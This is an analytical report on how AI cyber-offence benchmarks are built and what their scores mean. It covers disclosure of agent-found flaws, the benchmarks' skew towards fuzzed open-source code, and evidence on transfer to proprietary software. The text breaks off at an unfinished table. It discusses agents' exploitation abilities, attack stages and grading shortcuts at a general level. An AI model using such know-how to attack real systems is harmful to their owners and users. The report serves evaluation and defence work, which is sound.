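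The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the UK's Computer Misuse Act make unauthorised access to a computer a crime, so an unauthorised test is illegal whatever the attacker intends to publish. In 2022, the US Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't stop the companies that own the servers from suing. Microsoft's Windows licence also prohibits customers from using its internet features to gain unauthorised access to any service, account or network.

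Open-source software lets an evaluator recreate a service in a laboratory. Most of the apps that Zhang, Huang and colleagues chose need a server, so the researchers ran each server themselves and filled it with invented accounts, messages and files. In one part of the test, the agent had an ordinary user's account and tried to exceed its permissions, for example by reaching another user's data. That other user was invented too, so nobody outside the laboratory was at risk.

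The lawful way to test a live commercial service is with the owner's permission, which many companies give in advance through bug bounty programmes. These programmes often include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. The standard safe harbour that the bounty platform HackerOne offers its clients waives conflicting terms of service and covers bypassing technical protections. A company can promise this only for itself, so researchers may still need permission from its cloud provider. The rules usually name the systems that researchers may attack, and they prohibit disruption and access to other people's data. Many also restrict automated testing, and running a hundred AI agents in parallel would be an extreme form of it.

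Bounty programmes are better suited to finding new flaws than to benchmarking. If the first of ten models finds a flaw in the FrameVault website and the evaluator reports it, as the programme requires, the company will repair it before the tenth model is tested. If the evaluator waits until all the tests are over to report it, customers stay exposed and the evaluator may lose the protection of the safe harbour.

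### Vendor consent and the risks of public targets

Legal restrictions have not stopped researchers from studying proprietary software. *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (2026) tested agents on 20 Windows COM objects, components that let Windows programs use one another's functions, and Kim and colleagues published results on 12 parts of the Windows kernel. Some products have trial versions that are free for a few weeks. An owner can also waive any term in its licence, and could lend an evaluator old versions or a private copy of a hosted service. Kim and colleagues received a smaller form of help from the company Vector 35, which gave them licences for its decompiler, Binary Ninja.

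An evaluator who needs consent depends on the company whose product may look bad. The company can refuse, ask to see the results first, or withdraw when a new model starts finding serious flaws. The firms most willing to take part are probably those most confident in their security, so a benchmark that relies on consent could underestimate how vulnerable proprietary software is in general.

One drawback of openness is contamination, which *OpenAnt* (2026) considers likely for public code and benchmarks. Another is that attackers can download public targets too, and a container with a vulnerable program and a working grader is a convenient place to practise. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) considers this risk but releases its attack test cases anyway, because it expects defenders to gain more than attackers.

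That judgement is easier to defend for a flaw that developers fixed years ago than for one that many systems still have. Some indirect evidence on the size of the risk comes from Lbath and colleagues, who examined a decade of public vulnerability records and found no noticeable change so far in the time between a flaw's disclosure and attacks on it. They studied AI's effect on security as a whole, so their finding can't rule out harm from a particular benchmark, but it doesn't suggest that attackers have sped up dramatically since such material became common.

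### Reporting the new flaws that agents find

Agents in a benchmark sometimes find flaws that nobody knew about, and the evaluator then has information that could endanger real users. Zhang, Huang and colleagues found 23 such flaws while building and running their tests. They reported all of them to the apps' maintainers, who had confirmed 12 by publication and fixed seven of those. Six had public CVEs. The paper describes only the flaws already public. The researchers released the apps, the testing software and runnable tasks for five of the public flaws, but they withheld the agents' exploits and logs, which could help someone attack versions still in use.

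*AgentXploit* instead lists each of its eight extra findings with the project's name and a short description, such as an agent that copies any public code repository without checking whether to trust it. An attacker learns less from this than from a working exploit, but still learns where to look.

Open-source maintainers may struggle to keep up with these reports. Many are volunteers, and with AI agents, writing a report takes much less effort than checking one. According to a HackerOne post from May 2026, cited by Zhang, Huang and colleagues, the number of reports had more than doubled since February. Nextcloud, which makes one of the apps in their benchmark, suspended its paid bounties in April. A benchmark that produces dozens of unverified reports would add to this burden, but supplying a repeatable demonstration with each report, and perhaps a proposed patch, would reduce the work.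 With open-source software, the evaluator can write and test the patch before contacting anyone.

With proprietary software, only the owner can fix a flaw, and outsiders learn little about what happens after they report it. Kim and colleagues don't say in their paper whether they reported their 146 Windows flaws to Microsoft, so readers can't tell whether the flaws remained after nine months of updates because Microsoft didn't know about them or because it considered them minor.

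Open-source and proprietary targets also differ in what evaluators can share after a repair. Zhang, Huang and colleagues plan to release the remaining vulnerable versions of their apps as the fixes come out, and each version will give other laboratories a new task with a known answer. If FrameVault's maker repairs a flaw that an agent found, its customers are safer, but the company still owns the vulnerable version, and the evaluator can't turn it into a task for anyone else without the company's permission.

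## What software and which flaws are left out

Criminals can attack FrameVault even though its licences stop evaluators from sharing it. Attackers target software that gives them data, money or access, while benchmark designers need programs they can rebuild and share. Critics say the two groups end up choosing very different software. Several organisations track the flaws that attackers use, which makes it possible to estimate the difference.

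### What attackers exploit

The best-known record is the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. CISA adds a CVE once it has reliable evidence of an attack, according to Lbath and colleagues, who use the catalogue to measure how soon attacks follow disclosure. They don't separate open-source from proprietary software. The catalogue has no field for a product's licence, but it lists the vendor, which is enough for a rough count. heise's *CISA catalog of attacked vulnerabilities grew by 20 percent in 2025* includes a ranking by the security company Cyble of the eleven vendors with the most flaws that year. The table sorts them by the licence of their main products.

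| Vendor or project | Flaws in 2025 | Main products |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 39 | Proprietary |
| Apple | 9 | Proprietary |
| Cisco, Fortinet | 8 each | Proprietary |
| Ivanti | 7 | Proprietary |
| Citrix, D-Link, Oracle, SonicWall | 5 each | Proprietary |
| Google Chromium, Linux kernel | 7 each | Open source |
| **Total** | **105** | **91 proprietary, 14 open source** |

On this count, 87% of the flaws were in proprietary products. The figure leaves out vendors with fewer than five flaws, and open-source projects may be more common among them. The two groups also overlap, because many proprietary products contain open-source parts. Cisco Talos, the networking company's security research group, notes that components such as Log4j, an open-source logging tool, are often built into older applications.

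The whole catalogue held 1,590 flaws on 10 May 2026, according to the tally in *Vulnerabilities & Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026). Ten mainly proprietary vendors, led by Microsoft with 370, accounted for 806 (51%). Apache, Linux and Android, which are mainly open source, had 80 (5%). Most of the rest are in products from vendors outside the tally's top 15, so the proprietary share could be anywhere from about half to 95%.

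Charrier and colleagues' yearly count for Google covers only zero-days. Of the 90 in 2025, Microsoft had 25, Google 11 and Apple 8, according to SecurityWeek's *Google: Half of 2025's 90 Exploited Zero-Days Aimed at Enterprises*. Google's share probably includes flaws in Chrome and Android, which are largely open source. Charrier and colleagues also place 21 of the 90 in security and networking products for businesses, where Cisco and Fortinet are frequent targets. If those 21 don't overlap with the 33 from Microsoft and Apple, the two groups make up 60% of the total, not counting other proprietary software.

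A list from VulnCheck, a company that sells data on exploited flaws, looks quite different. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) counts 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of the year. A third are in content management systems, the software behind many websites, and many of those are in WordPress plugins. WordPress and most of its plugins are open source. VulnCheck also puts real vulnerable computers online to see who attacks them. It saw attacks on 61 of the 495 flaws, only 12 of which were in CISA's catalogue. In its review of 2025, VulnCheck (2026) ranked network devices first, content management systems second and other open-source software third. The ranking covers 884 flaws, according to Garrity (2026), who wrote the review.

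Each list depends partly on who is looking for exploited flaws. Patchstack and Wordfence, which specialise in WordPress security, were the first to report 90 of VulnCheck's 495 flaws. Recorded Future (2026), another security company, identified only 215 exploited flaws, in business operating systems, application frameworks and tools for managing networks and security. None of these counts measures harm, so a flaw in a plugin on a few hundred websites counts as much as one in Windows. The critics are right that attackers exploit a great deal of proprietary software. It appears to be the majority on CISA's and Google's lists, though the exact share depends heavily on the list.

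### What the missing targets demand of an attacker

Benchmarks cover far less than these lists. Wang and colleagues compare ExploitGym with eleven earlier benchmarks. Two consist of capture-the-flag puzzles, and the other nine test userspace software, meaning programs that run outside the operating system's core, or kernel. None of the eleven covers a browser or a kernel. ExploitGym adds both, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it has no tasks on Windows, iOS or Android, or on the applications that run on them.

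Operating systems, including those on phones, accounted for 39 of the 90 zero-days in Google's count, more than any other category. Someone attacking Windows has to work from binaries and learn the behaviour of components that Linux doesn't have. Attacks on phones often need several flaws in a row, because each one gets the attacker past only one layer of defence. Charrier and colleagues describe multiple attacks from 2025 that combined three or more flaws. An ExploitGym task starts from one given flaw, so it tests only part of such an attack.

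The same problem arises with browsers. A browser runs each website's code in a sandbox that limits the damage a malicious page can do. Charrier and colleagues examined several 2025 attacks that escaped from browser sandboxes and found that all of them relied on components of the particular operating system or hardware the browser ran on. In ExploitGym, the agent attacks V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, as a separate program with no browser around it, so it never has to escape the browser's sandbox.

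Old versions of proprietary systems matter too. On 20 May 2026, CISA (2026) listed flaws from 2008 to 2010 in Windows, Internet Explorer and Adobe Acrobat. To include them, an evaluator would need software that its makers stopped supporting long ago.

Network appliances are devices such as firewalls, routers and the gateways that let employees connect from home. They run firmware, which is software that the manufacturer builds into the device. An attacker has to obtain the firmware, sometimes decrypt it, and then run it on the device or an imitation of its hardware. A benchmark that supplies a working container skips these steps. Fourteen of the 2025 zero-days affected devices at the edge of an organisation's network. Charrier and colleagues think the true number is higher, because most of these devices can't run the monitoring software that would reveal an attack.

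Many attacks on appliances also involve products that will never get a fix. In a separate report on edge devices, Garrity (2026) found that 65% of the flaws used by botnets, networks of hijacked machines, were in products that the manufacturer had definitely or probably stopped supporting. Only 23.7% of the exploited flaws in the report appeared in CISA's catalogue, so a benchmark built from that catalogue would miss most of them.

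Business software presents different difficulties. Oracle E-Business Suite, which large companies use for tasks such as accounting and purchasing, combines many linked programs, user accounts and settings that vary from customer to customer. An attacker has to understand how these fit together, and an evaluator would have to simulate a realistic company to test whether an agent can. Criminals were exploiting flaws in the suite by 9 August 2025, weeks before Oracle released a patch. They later emailed executives at many companies that use the suite, claiming to have stolen the companies' data.

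Industrial controllers operate machinery such as pumps and production lines. In a news release on the second quarter of 2026, the security company Rapid7 reported that groups aligned with Iran, North Korea and Russia attacked critical infrastructure and businesses, using tactics that included targeting industrial control systems. An attacker needs to know these systems' specialised protocols and something about the machinery. Crashing a water pump's controller could be an attacker's whole aim, whereas crashing PhotoShelf gains them very little. ExploitGym would score the controller crash as a failure because it counts only attacks that run unauthorised code.

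Hosted services, which evaluators cannot copy, are also largely missing from the exploitation counts. A provider can fix a flaw on its own servers without customers installing anything, and it often doesn't request a CVE. The published counts therefore probably understate how much attacked software the benchmarks leave out. Attacks on these services are also black-box, and the provider's staff may notice and block them.

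### The skew within open source

Even among open-source programs, the benchmarks are skewed towards flaws found by fuzzing. Most of ExploitGym's userspace tasks come from CyberGym, which draws on OSS-Fuzz.

A fuzzer needs an entry point, a small piece of code that passes the generated input to one part of the program. It also needs a sign that something has gone wrong, usually a crash. PhotoShelf's missing length check meets both conditions. The flaw in Lunary that let users delete other people's projects doesn't cause a crash, so a fuzzer would probably never find it. As a result, the stock consists mainly of memory errors in C and C++ programs, in code that a fuzzer can reach.

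Wang and colleagues tried to broaden the selection by adding flaws that people had found by means other than fuzzing, such as reading the code. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write the missing inputs that trigger these flaws. But they took the flaws from projects that OSS-Fuzz was already testing, and kept only those they could trigger from their chosen entry points. The additions therefore broaden the ways the flaws were found more than the kinds of software included.

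Attackers use a wider range. Memory errors made up roughly 35% of the zero-days in Google's 2025 count. Charrier and colleagues describe three other common groups:

- Injection and deserialization flaws, in which a program treats an attacker's input as commands or as trusted data. They were especially important in business products.
- Access-control flaws, which let an attacker skip a login or exceed an account's permissions. Many were in edge devices.
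- Logic and design flaws, in which the program works as its developers intended but the design is insecure.

An agent could be excellent at finding missing length checks but poor at noticing that a firewall's administration page doesn't require a password. A benchmark of memory errors would test only the first skill. CVE-Bench and BountyBench include web flaws that are not memory errors, but both are far smaller than CyberGym.

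Fuzzers may also find different kinds of memory errors from those that attackers value. ExploitGym's V8 tasks come partly from Google's fuzzing system and partly from human reports, and agents succeeded more often on the human-reported flaws. Wang and colleagues suggest that people tend to report flaws with a clear, serious effect, whereas many crashes found by fuzzers are shallow or hard to exploit. If so, a benchmark based mostly on fuzzing contains many flaws that a real attacker would ignore, and some that nobody could exploit.

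Benchmarks probably contain few flaws in WordPress plugins and AI tools because those flaws come without OSS-Fuzz's stored inputs. Licences can't explain the skew, since evaluators may copy a WordPress plugin as freely as an image library, and may also copy many of the AI tools that attackers have begun to exploit. VulnCheck counted 28 exploited flaws in AI products in the first half of 2026, many of them in open-source projects. In one of these projects, Langflow, attackers stole credentials and installed cryptocurrency miners. *Full CISA KEV catalog*, a copy of CISA's list of exploited flaws, shows that CISA added a flaw in Ray, an open-source tool for running AI workloads, on 17 August 2026.

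### Several benchmarks, one source of flaws

Because the benchmarks share this stock, good results on several of them are weaker evidence of general skill than they appear. Suppose an agent scores well on CyberGym, ExploitGym and a developer's private test that uses OSS-Fuzz projects. Some tasks in the first two involve the same flaw in the same program, which the agent has to trigger in CyberGym and exploit in ExploitGym. Many of the other tasks involve similar mistakes in similar code. If the agent has only become better at analysing C programs that read complicated files, all three scores will rise, and none of them will show whether it has improved at attacking firewalls or business software.

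Errors in the source records spread to later benchmarks in the same way. A benchmark that used OSS-Fuzz's original records, for example, would inherit the incomplete fixes that CyberGym corrected.

The overlap can also make an estimate look too precise. Lbath and colleagues pooled scores from twelve security benchmarks and estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download, are about eight months behind closed ones, with a range of 5.4 to 10 months. If several of the benchmarks draw on the same flaws, they provide fewer than twelve independent tests, and the range should probably be wider.

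CyberGym and ExploitGym set different tasks. ExploitGym removes the sanitizers that CyberGym uses to detect crashes, because a sanitizer stops the program before an agent can exploit the flaw. An agent that does well on both has shown that it can trigger flaws and exploit them, but only in software from one population.

### Errors in both directions

Scores on open-source targets may understate the danger to proprietary software that outsiders have examined less closely. OSS-Fuzz tests its projects continuously, so many of their easy flaws are already gone. Charrier and colleagues found that common problems in the appliances attackers exploited in 2025 included missing input checks and incomplete permission checks, which they call "basic systemic failures". Many injection flaws also give an attacker reliable control without the difficult memory manipulation that ExploitGym requires. A model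 that fails nearly all of ExploitGym's tasks could therefore still break into a carelessly written appliance.

Public CVE records offer some support for the idea that proprietary code holds many undiscovered flaws. From January to October 2026, vendors and projects published 2.8 times as many CVE records for their own software as a year earlier, while third parties published 1.6 times as many. Lbath and colleagues infer that the owners of code have gained the most from AI-based discovery so far, since they could always read it. Six organisations, including Oracle and Microsoft, accounted for two thirds of the overall increase, which fits the view that many flaws remained in code that outsiders found hard to examine.

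But the six also included the Linux kernel and Chrome. Lbath and colleagues also found that reports of severe flaws at least ten years old were 6 to 11 times as frequent in mid to late 2026 as in 2025, in the Linux kernel and open-source packages as well as in Windows. Years of public scrutiny had evidently left many serious flaws in open code too. These records don't establish that proprietary programs contain more easy flaws, though that remains plausible.

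The scores may also overstate the danger, because benchmarks give agents help that an attacker may lack. In ExploitGym's standard setting, the agent receives the source code, build instructions, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It can also reset the target after a failed attempt. Someone attacking FrameVault would have none of this help and would start with the compiled program at most.

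ExploitGym's main results also come from programs with their standard defences switched off. When Wang and colleagues reran the successful tasks with the defences on, Claude Mythos Preview's number of successes fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. Commercial products differ in which defences they use, so neither set of numbers applies directly to them.

The usual assumption that outsiders see only the binary is too optimistic for some well-resourced attackers, who may also have the source code. Charrier and colleagues describe a 2025 espionage campaign, which they link to China, that targeted technology companies' intellectual property, potentially including source code. With stolen code, the intruders could look for new flaws in the companies' products and then attack the companies' customers. Their position would be closer to that of an agent in an open-source benchmark.

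These errors don't necessarily cancel out. If the lack of scrutiny matters most, as it may for a badly written router, the benchmark score will understate the risk. For a well-defended program whose source has never leaked, the score may overstate it. No fixed adjustment to the score can therefore correct for the omission.

### From a score to a system card

Lbath and colleagues note that laboratories assess their thresholds for cyber capability mostly through their own evaluations. In the in-house OSS-Fuzz test reported in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, Claude Mythos 5 fully took over more targets than Opus 5 did. This is direct evidence that Mythos 5 is better at exploiting flaws in that group of programs. It supports the conclusion that Mythos 5 is also more dangerous to a company that depends on Windows, Cisco firewalls and Oracle software only if the difference holds for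 those products. Four of the card's five evaluations use open-source programs and include none of these products, and the fifth uses simulated attacks.

Defenders of the benchmarks answer that a fixed set of tasks can show whether a new model is better than the last one, even if the tasks don't represent all software. Wang and colleagues similarly argue for scoring only attacks that use the intended flaw, because this allows a controlled comparison between agents. Adding a few Windows programs that other laboratories couldn't obtain would make the test more realistic but harder to check.

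Lbath and colleagues provide some evidence that such comparisons of models' test scores are informative about performance elsewhere. In eight cases, they inferred that a widely available model could match what another model had done on real software. They required that it score at least as well on several independent measures, that a suitable agent exist for it and that other sources support the match. Direct evidence has borne out seven of the eight inferences, and the last is untested. Eight cases are few, however, and the inferences didn't rest on scores alone.

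The reply is less convincing when the ranking itself depends on which software the benchmark includes. ExploitGym contains an example:

| Domain | Tasks | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Userspace programs | 520 | 107 | 71 |
| V8 | 185 | 38 | 27 |
| Linux kernel | 193 | 12 | 22 |
| All | 898 | 157 | 120 |

Mythos Preview scored higher overall, but GPT-5.5 exploited almost twice as many kernel flaws. Kernel tasks make up 21% of the benchmark. If they made up more than about 56%, GPT-5.5 would come first at the same success rates. The kernel numbers are small, each model had one attempt per task, and Mythos Preview received slightly different instructions, so GPT-5.5's lead on kernel flaws could be partly due to chance or the instructions. GPT-5.5 still led with the defences on, exploiting eight kernel flaws to Mythos Preview's three.

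If one model can beat another on a C library but lose to it on the Linux kernel, their order might also reverse between the Linux kernel and a Cisco firewall. When a system card reports results separately for each kind of software, as Wang and colleagues do, readers can at least see whether one model leads on every kind tested. A single total hides any reversals among them, and neither format can reveal reversals on software the benchmark leaves out.

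## The case that skill on open-source software carries over

Scores on open-source targets would still indicate how well an agent could attack Windows or a Cisco firewall if attacking those products took much the same skill. Some closed-source products also contain open-source code. Suppose that FrameVault, the fictional closed-source photo program, opens pictures with an open-source image library. An agent that finds a flaw in the library has probably also found a way to attack FrameVault without needing FrameVault's source code.

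### Open-source components in proprietary products

Nearly all commercial developers build software with open-source components. Black Duck, a company that checks software for such components, audited 947 commercial codebases between November 2024 and October 2025. Its *Open Source Security and Risk Analysis* (2026) reports that 98% of them contained open-source code. The average application had 1,180 open-source components, up from 911 a year earlier.

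Black Duck found at least one known flaw in the components of 87% of the codebases, and one that posed a critical risk in 44%. Four old flaws in jQuery, a library that many web pages use, each appeared in 25% to 28% of the codebases, years after fixes came out. An agent that can exploit disclosed flaws in open-source libraries would therefore have many potential targets in proprietary products.

The 98% figure is limited evidence, because a codebase with a single open-source component counts as much as one made almost entirely of such components. It doesn't measure how much of the code is open source, or how many of the flaws that attackers exploit are in that part. The sample also isn't random, since the codebases come from Black Duck's own audits, many of which accompanied a merger or acquisition. Of these codebases, 415 are business software or online services, and an operating system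 or a firewall's firmware may contain a very different mix of open-source and proprietary code.

A known flaw in a component doesn't always affect the product that uses it. FrameVault might include the faulty library but never call the function that contains the mistake. Counts of known flaws also depend on record-keeping. The average per codebase rose from 280 to 581 in a year, partly because the Linux kernel's developers had begun assigning CVE IDs themselves. That change raised new kernel CVEs from 290 in 2023 to over 3,500 in 2024. The median codebase had only 78 known flaws.

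An attacker also has to find out which components a product contains. Black Duck identified 84% of them automatically, mostly from lists that developers' own tools maintain. An attacker who has only FrameVault's compiled program doesn't have those lists and must identify the library and its version from the machine code. In most open-source benchmarks, the agent doesn't have to do this because the evaluator tells it which program it is attacking.

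### Attacks that don't use the source

In a black-box attack on a website, the agent has no source code to read, whether the site's software is open source or proprietary. CVE-Bench tests this kind of attack on 40 flaws in open-source web applications. To build it, Zhu and colleagues started with every CVE published between 1 May and 14 June 2024. They kept the critical flaws, which have a severity score of at least 9 out of 10, and dropped any they couldn't reproduce or that occurred only on a particular platform such as Windows. Twelve of the 40 are in content management software, seven in AI tools and six in business management software. Setting up each application and reproducing its flaw took 5 to 24 hours of work.

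Even in the zero-day setting, the agent receives the application's address, the eight possible goals and a list of forbidden attacks, such as guessing passwords by brute force. If the application has no text-based interface, the agent also gets basic instructions for using it. The one-day setting adds a description of the vulnerability, which can be quite specific. For Tutor LMS, a WordPress plugin for online courses, the agent learns that several functions don't check the user's permissions, so someone without an account can change or delete data.

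Zhu and colleagues tested three agents running OpenAI's GPT-4o, with five attempts at each task. The published figures for the best result differ. The paper's results section gives 13% in the zero-day setting and 25% in the one-day setting, but its introduction gives 13% for the one-day setting. Daniel Kang, presenting the work in a talk, put the zero-day and one-day figures at about 10% and 15%, and *CyberEvolver* lists them as 10% and 12.5%. In February 2026, OpenAI reported a far higher result of 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex, on 34 of the tasks.

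The 90% comes from the first version of the benchmark. A later audit found problems with how that version judged success, and version 2.0 corrected them. Version 2.1 stopped counting a file upload as success and required the agent to run its own code on the server. The GPT-4o results also predate these corrections, so the errors affected both sets of figures. A stronger agent may, however, be better at finding unintended shortcuts.

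Some early successes suggest that the skill would carry over. One team of agents used sqlmap, an existing tool that tests websites for a common type of database flaw. Reading data from a database made up 68% of that team's successes in the zero-day setting, and sqlmap works the same way on a proprietary site. Another agent, AutoGPT, had the description of a flaw in a payroll program but broke in through an easier one in the login form, which it found by trying standard attacks on several pages. A commercial payroll program with the same flaw would have been just as vulnerable.

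An unfamiliar commercial site could still be harder, because an agent may recognise a public program even from outside. WordPress administration pages, for example, have the same addresses on most sites, and a model that has read the code or the manual doesn't need to search for them. Agents in the 2025 experiments often failed because they didn't explore enough, and a site that a company wrote for itself would require more exploration.

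A whole corporate network tests more than a single website does. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, in which the agent must steal data from a protected internal database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones. The agent has to explore the network, exploit flaws, steal login details, move from one machine to another and reverse-engineer software. It uses Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with hacking tools, and has a limit of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write.

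AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on simulations of this kind in April 2026. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, which AISI received later, completed the attack in six of ten attempts, while GPT-5.5 completed it in three. With ten attempts each, that difference could easily be luck. The newer Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system that no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts.

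It isn't clear how much of the software in The Last Ones is proprietary. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* describes the types of step but doesn't name the products on the machines. In *Cyber Ranges for AI*, the security company SpecterOps confirms that it designed and built simulations for AISI, but this doesn't settle the question. Most corporate networks run on Windows, so a realistic simulation probably includes Windows machines. The reverse-engineering steps suggest that the agent must analyse at least one program without its source code, but the designers may have written that program for the exercise. Without a list of products, a completed run isn't evidence of success against proprietary software specifically.

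The Last Ones supports transfer in a different way, because part of the attack is stealing a password and logging in with it. That doesn't exploit a software flaw, so it depends little on who owns the code. This step can fail if someone notices the login, though, and AISI cautions that its results don't show how well agents would do against companies that actively defend their systems.

### When the owner supplies the source

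FrameVault's maker could give an agent the program's complete source code, which would put the agent in much the same position as in an open-source benchmark. Microsoft has done this with Windows. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes MDASH, a system of more than 100 specialised agents running on several models. Some of the agents search the code for flaws, others argue over whether each suspected flaw is real, and a further group tries to trigger it. Microsoft published MDASH's results on its own code together with a score on CyberGym:

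| Test | What MDASH had to do | Cases | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| StorageDrive | Find flaws that Microsoft had planted in a private sample driver | 21 | 100% |
| clfs.sys | Find past flaws in the Windows component that manages log files | 28 | 96% |
| tcpip.sys | Find past flaws in a Windows networking component | 7 | 100% |
| CyberGym | Trigger known flaws in open-source projects | 1,507 | 88.45% |

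Microsoft uses StorageDrive in job interviews for security researchers and has never published its code, so models are unlikely to have seen it in training. Microsoft also ran MDASH on unpatched versions of the two Windows components and counted how many of the flaws confirmed over five years MDASH rediscovered. MDASH's CyberGym score was the highest on the public leaderboard at the time, by about five points.

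MDASH also helped Microsoft's researchers find 16 new flaws in Windows networking and login components, four of them critical. These flaws are stronger evidence than the past cases because each led to a CVE and a fix, and no published answer existed for a model to memorise. Microsoft uses MDASH in its wider search for flaws in Windows code.

All these results are self-reported, however. Microsoft used a tool it was already testing with customers to find flaws in its own product, then confirmed and rated them itself. iTnews' *Microsoft's MDASH AI vulnerability scanner finds four critical Windows RCEs* points out that Microsoft didn't publish MDASH's false-positive rate, or how many suspected flaws the system produced before the researchers arrived at the 16. MDASH raised no false alarms on StorageDrive, but that test was a single run on one small driver.

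The tests on past flaws are also small. A system that finds 65% of such flaws would still find all seven in tcpip.sys about one time in 20. Microsoft warns that the clfs.sys result doesn't predict how many future flaws in that component MDASH will find.

The table doesn't show that Windows is easier to search than open-source software, because the tests differed. MDASH had a description of each CyberGym flaw but had to find the Windows flaws itself. Some of its CyberGym failures also came from the benchmark's design. In 82% of the cases where MDASH looked in the wrong part of a program, the task's description was vague. In other failures, it apparently found the right flaw but submitted the input in a format meant for a different fuzzer.

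The results also do not show that a CyberGym score predicts performance on Windows. They come from only one system, so they do not show whether a weaker system would have done worse on both CyberGym and Windows.

Microsoft's engineers also gave MDASH a lot of help. They wrote a plugin for clfs.sys that builds the log files the component reads, and Microsoft credits it with part of the 96%. Microsoft doesn't expect general models to have learned the internal rules of its file formats, which an outside attacker would have to work out. The engineers also designed the specialised agents by studying past CVEs and their patches. If those CVEs included any of the 35 past Windows flaws, the success rates are probably too high.

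General skill at analysing code seems useful on Windows, at least when the code's owner adds specialised knowledge. This finding is more relevant to defenders than to outsiders without the source. One of the new flaws involved six source files, and the best evidence that it was a mistake came from another place in the code where the developers had handled the same situation correctly. Someone with only the binary would have to reconstruct both pieces of code before comparing them.

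### Anthropic's claims about closed-source targets

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic's model can also attack proprietary software without its source code. The model first reconstructs plausible source code from a stripped binary. The researchers then give it both the reconstructed code and the binary, and ask it to look for flaws in the code and check them against the binary. Otherwise they follow the same procedure as with open-source projects. If this works, it is direct evidence that an agent's skill carries over to proprietary software.

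Carlini and colleagues say it worked on closed-source browsers and operating systems. They report flaws that could let an attacker crash servers remotely, take full control of a smartphone, or gain higher privileges on a desktop computer. They did this work offline and followed the vendors' bug bounty rules.

Outsiders could do little to check these claims when Anthropic published them in April 2026. None of the closed-source flaws had a public fix, so Carlini and colleagues named no products. Instead, they published two hashes, or digital fingerprints, of documents they promised to release after the vendors had dealt with the flaws. Anyone can then check that a released document matches its hash, which would show that Anthropic wrote it before the hash was published, but not that the flaw it describes is real.

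The open-source claims in the same account are easier to check because readers can look up the faulty code. Carlini and colleagues describe a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD, a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, and a flaw with its own CVE in the operating system FreeBSD.

Security contractors reviewed 198 of the model's flaw reports by hand. They agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them and came within one level in 98%. Anthropic paid the contractors, and the published figures don't separate closed-source flaws from open-source ones. Agreement about severity also doesn't measure how many suspected flaws were false alarms. The researchers could confirm memory errors in open-source programs with a sanitizer, and all 112 flaws that Anthropic had earlier found with Claude Opus 4.6 and reported to Firefox's developers were genuine. The sanitizer check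 isn't available for closed-source targets, so false alarms may be more common there.

AISI independently tested Mythos Preview on capture-the-flag tasks and simulated networks. According to The Decoder, the model solved 73% of the expert-level capture-the-flag tasks with a budget of 50 million tokens. These results support Anthropic's general account of the model's ability but don't confirm any of the closed-source findings.

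Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, a review of the public evidence, describes a sceptical argument that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of benchmarks, yet its release led to no cyber catastrophe. If benchmark skill carried over fully to the software that companies depend on, one might expect more damage. This is weak evidence against transfer, because safeguards in the model, quick patching or attackers' slowness to adopt new tools could each explain the lack of a catastrophe.

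A bigger weakness is that Carlini and colleagues don't report a success rate for closed-source programs. Their account is consistent with the model finding serious flaws in five of six programs, which would suggest that its skill carries over well, or in five of 500, which would suggest that it doesn't. The account can show that skill sometimes carries over, but not how reliably an open-source score predicts success on closed-source programs.

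### Whether secrecy makes flaws harder to find

The computer scientist Ross Anderson argued on theoretical grounds in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that, under certain assumptions, closing a program's source makes no difference to how long an attacker needs to find a flaw. If he is right, the time agents take to find a flaw in an open-source program should be a fair guide to the time they would need for a proprietary program of similar quality that people have tested for as long.

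In Anderson's model, testers try a program at random and fix each flaw they find. If testing finds a particular flaw at a rate E, the probability that it remains after testing time t is e^(−Et). This falls quickly for obvious flaws and slowly for obscure ones, which can take years to find. Adding up the effects of all the remaining flaws in a large program gives a failure rate of about K/t, where K depends on the quality of the original code. Doubling the testing time therefore halves the failure rate. The idea that reliability grows in proportion to testing goes back to a 1985 study of bugs in IBM's mainframe operating systems, and later studies supported it.

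Suppose K is 1, t is in hours, and a "failure" means someone finds a security flaw. If FrameVault were open source and people had tested it for 10,000 hours, the failure rate would be one per 10,000 hours, so an attacker would need 10,000 hours on average to find a flaw.

Now suppose that nobody has the source and that this makes flaws 10 times as hard to find, a factor Anderson calls λ. The testers' 10,000 hours achieve only as much as 1,000 hours would have with the source, so more flaws remain. An attacker with the source could find one in 1,000 hours, but without it the attacker works 10 times more slowly and again needs 10,000 hours. In symbols, the testers leave a failure rate of K/(t/λ), and the attacker's slower work divides it by λ, giving K/t.

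The factor doesn't cancel if FrameVault's own staff test the program with the source. Their 10,000 hours then count in full, but the attacker is still 10 times slower. The failure rate falls to K/(λt), and the attacker needs 100,000 hours.

Anderson expected this advantage to disappear quickly. A vendor might employ a few dozen testers who can read the source, while tens of thousands of customers try out an early version without seeing the source, and their effort soon outweighs the staff's. The table applies his formula to this case and to two he didn't work out: a vendor that also tests with AI agents, and an attacker who has stolen the source. It shows the average number of hours an attacker needs to find a flaw, with K at 1 and λ at 10.

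| Testing so far | Open source | Closed source | Closed source, stolen by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
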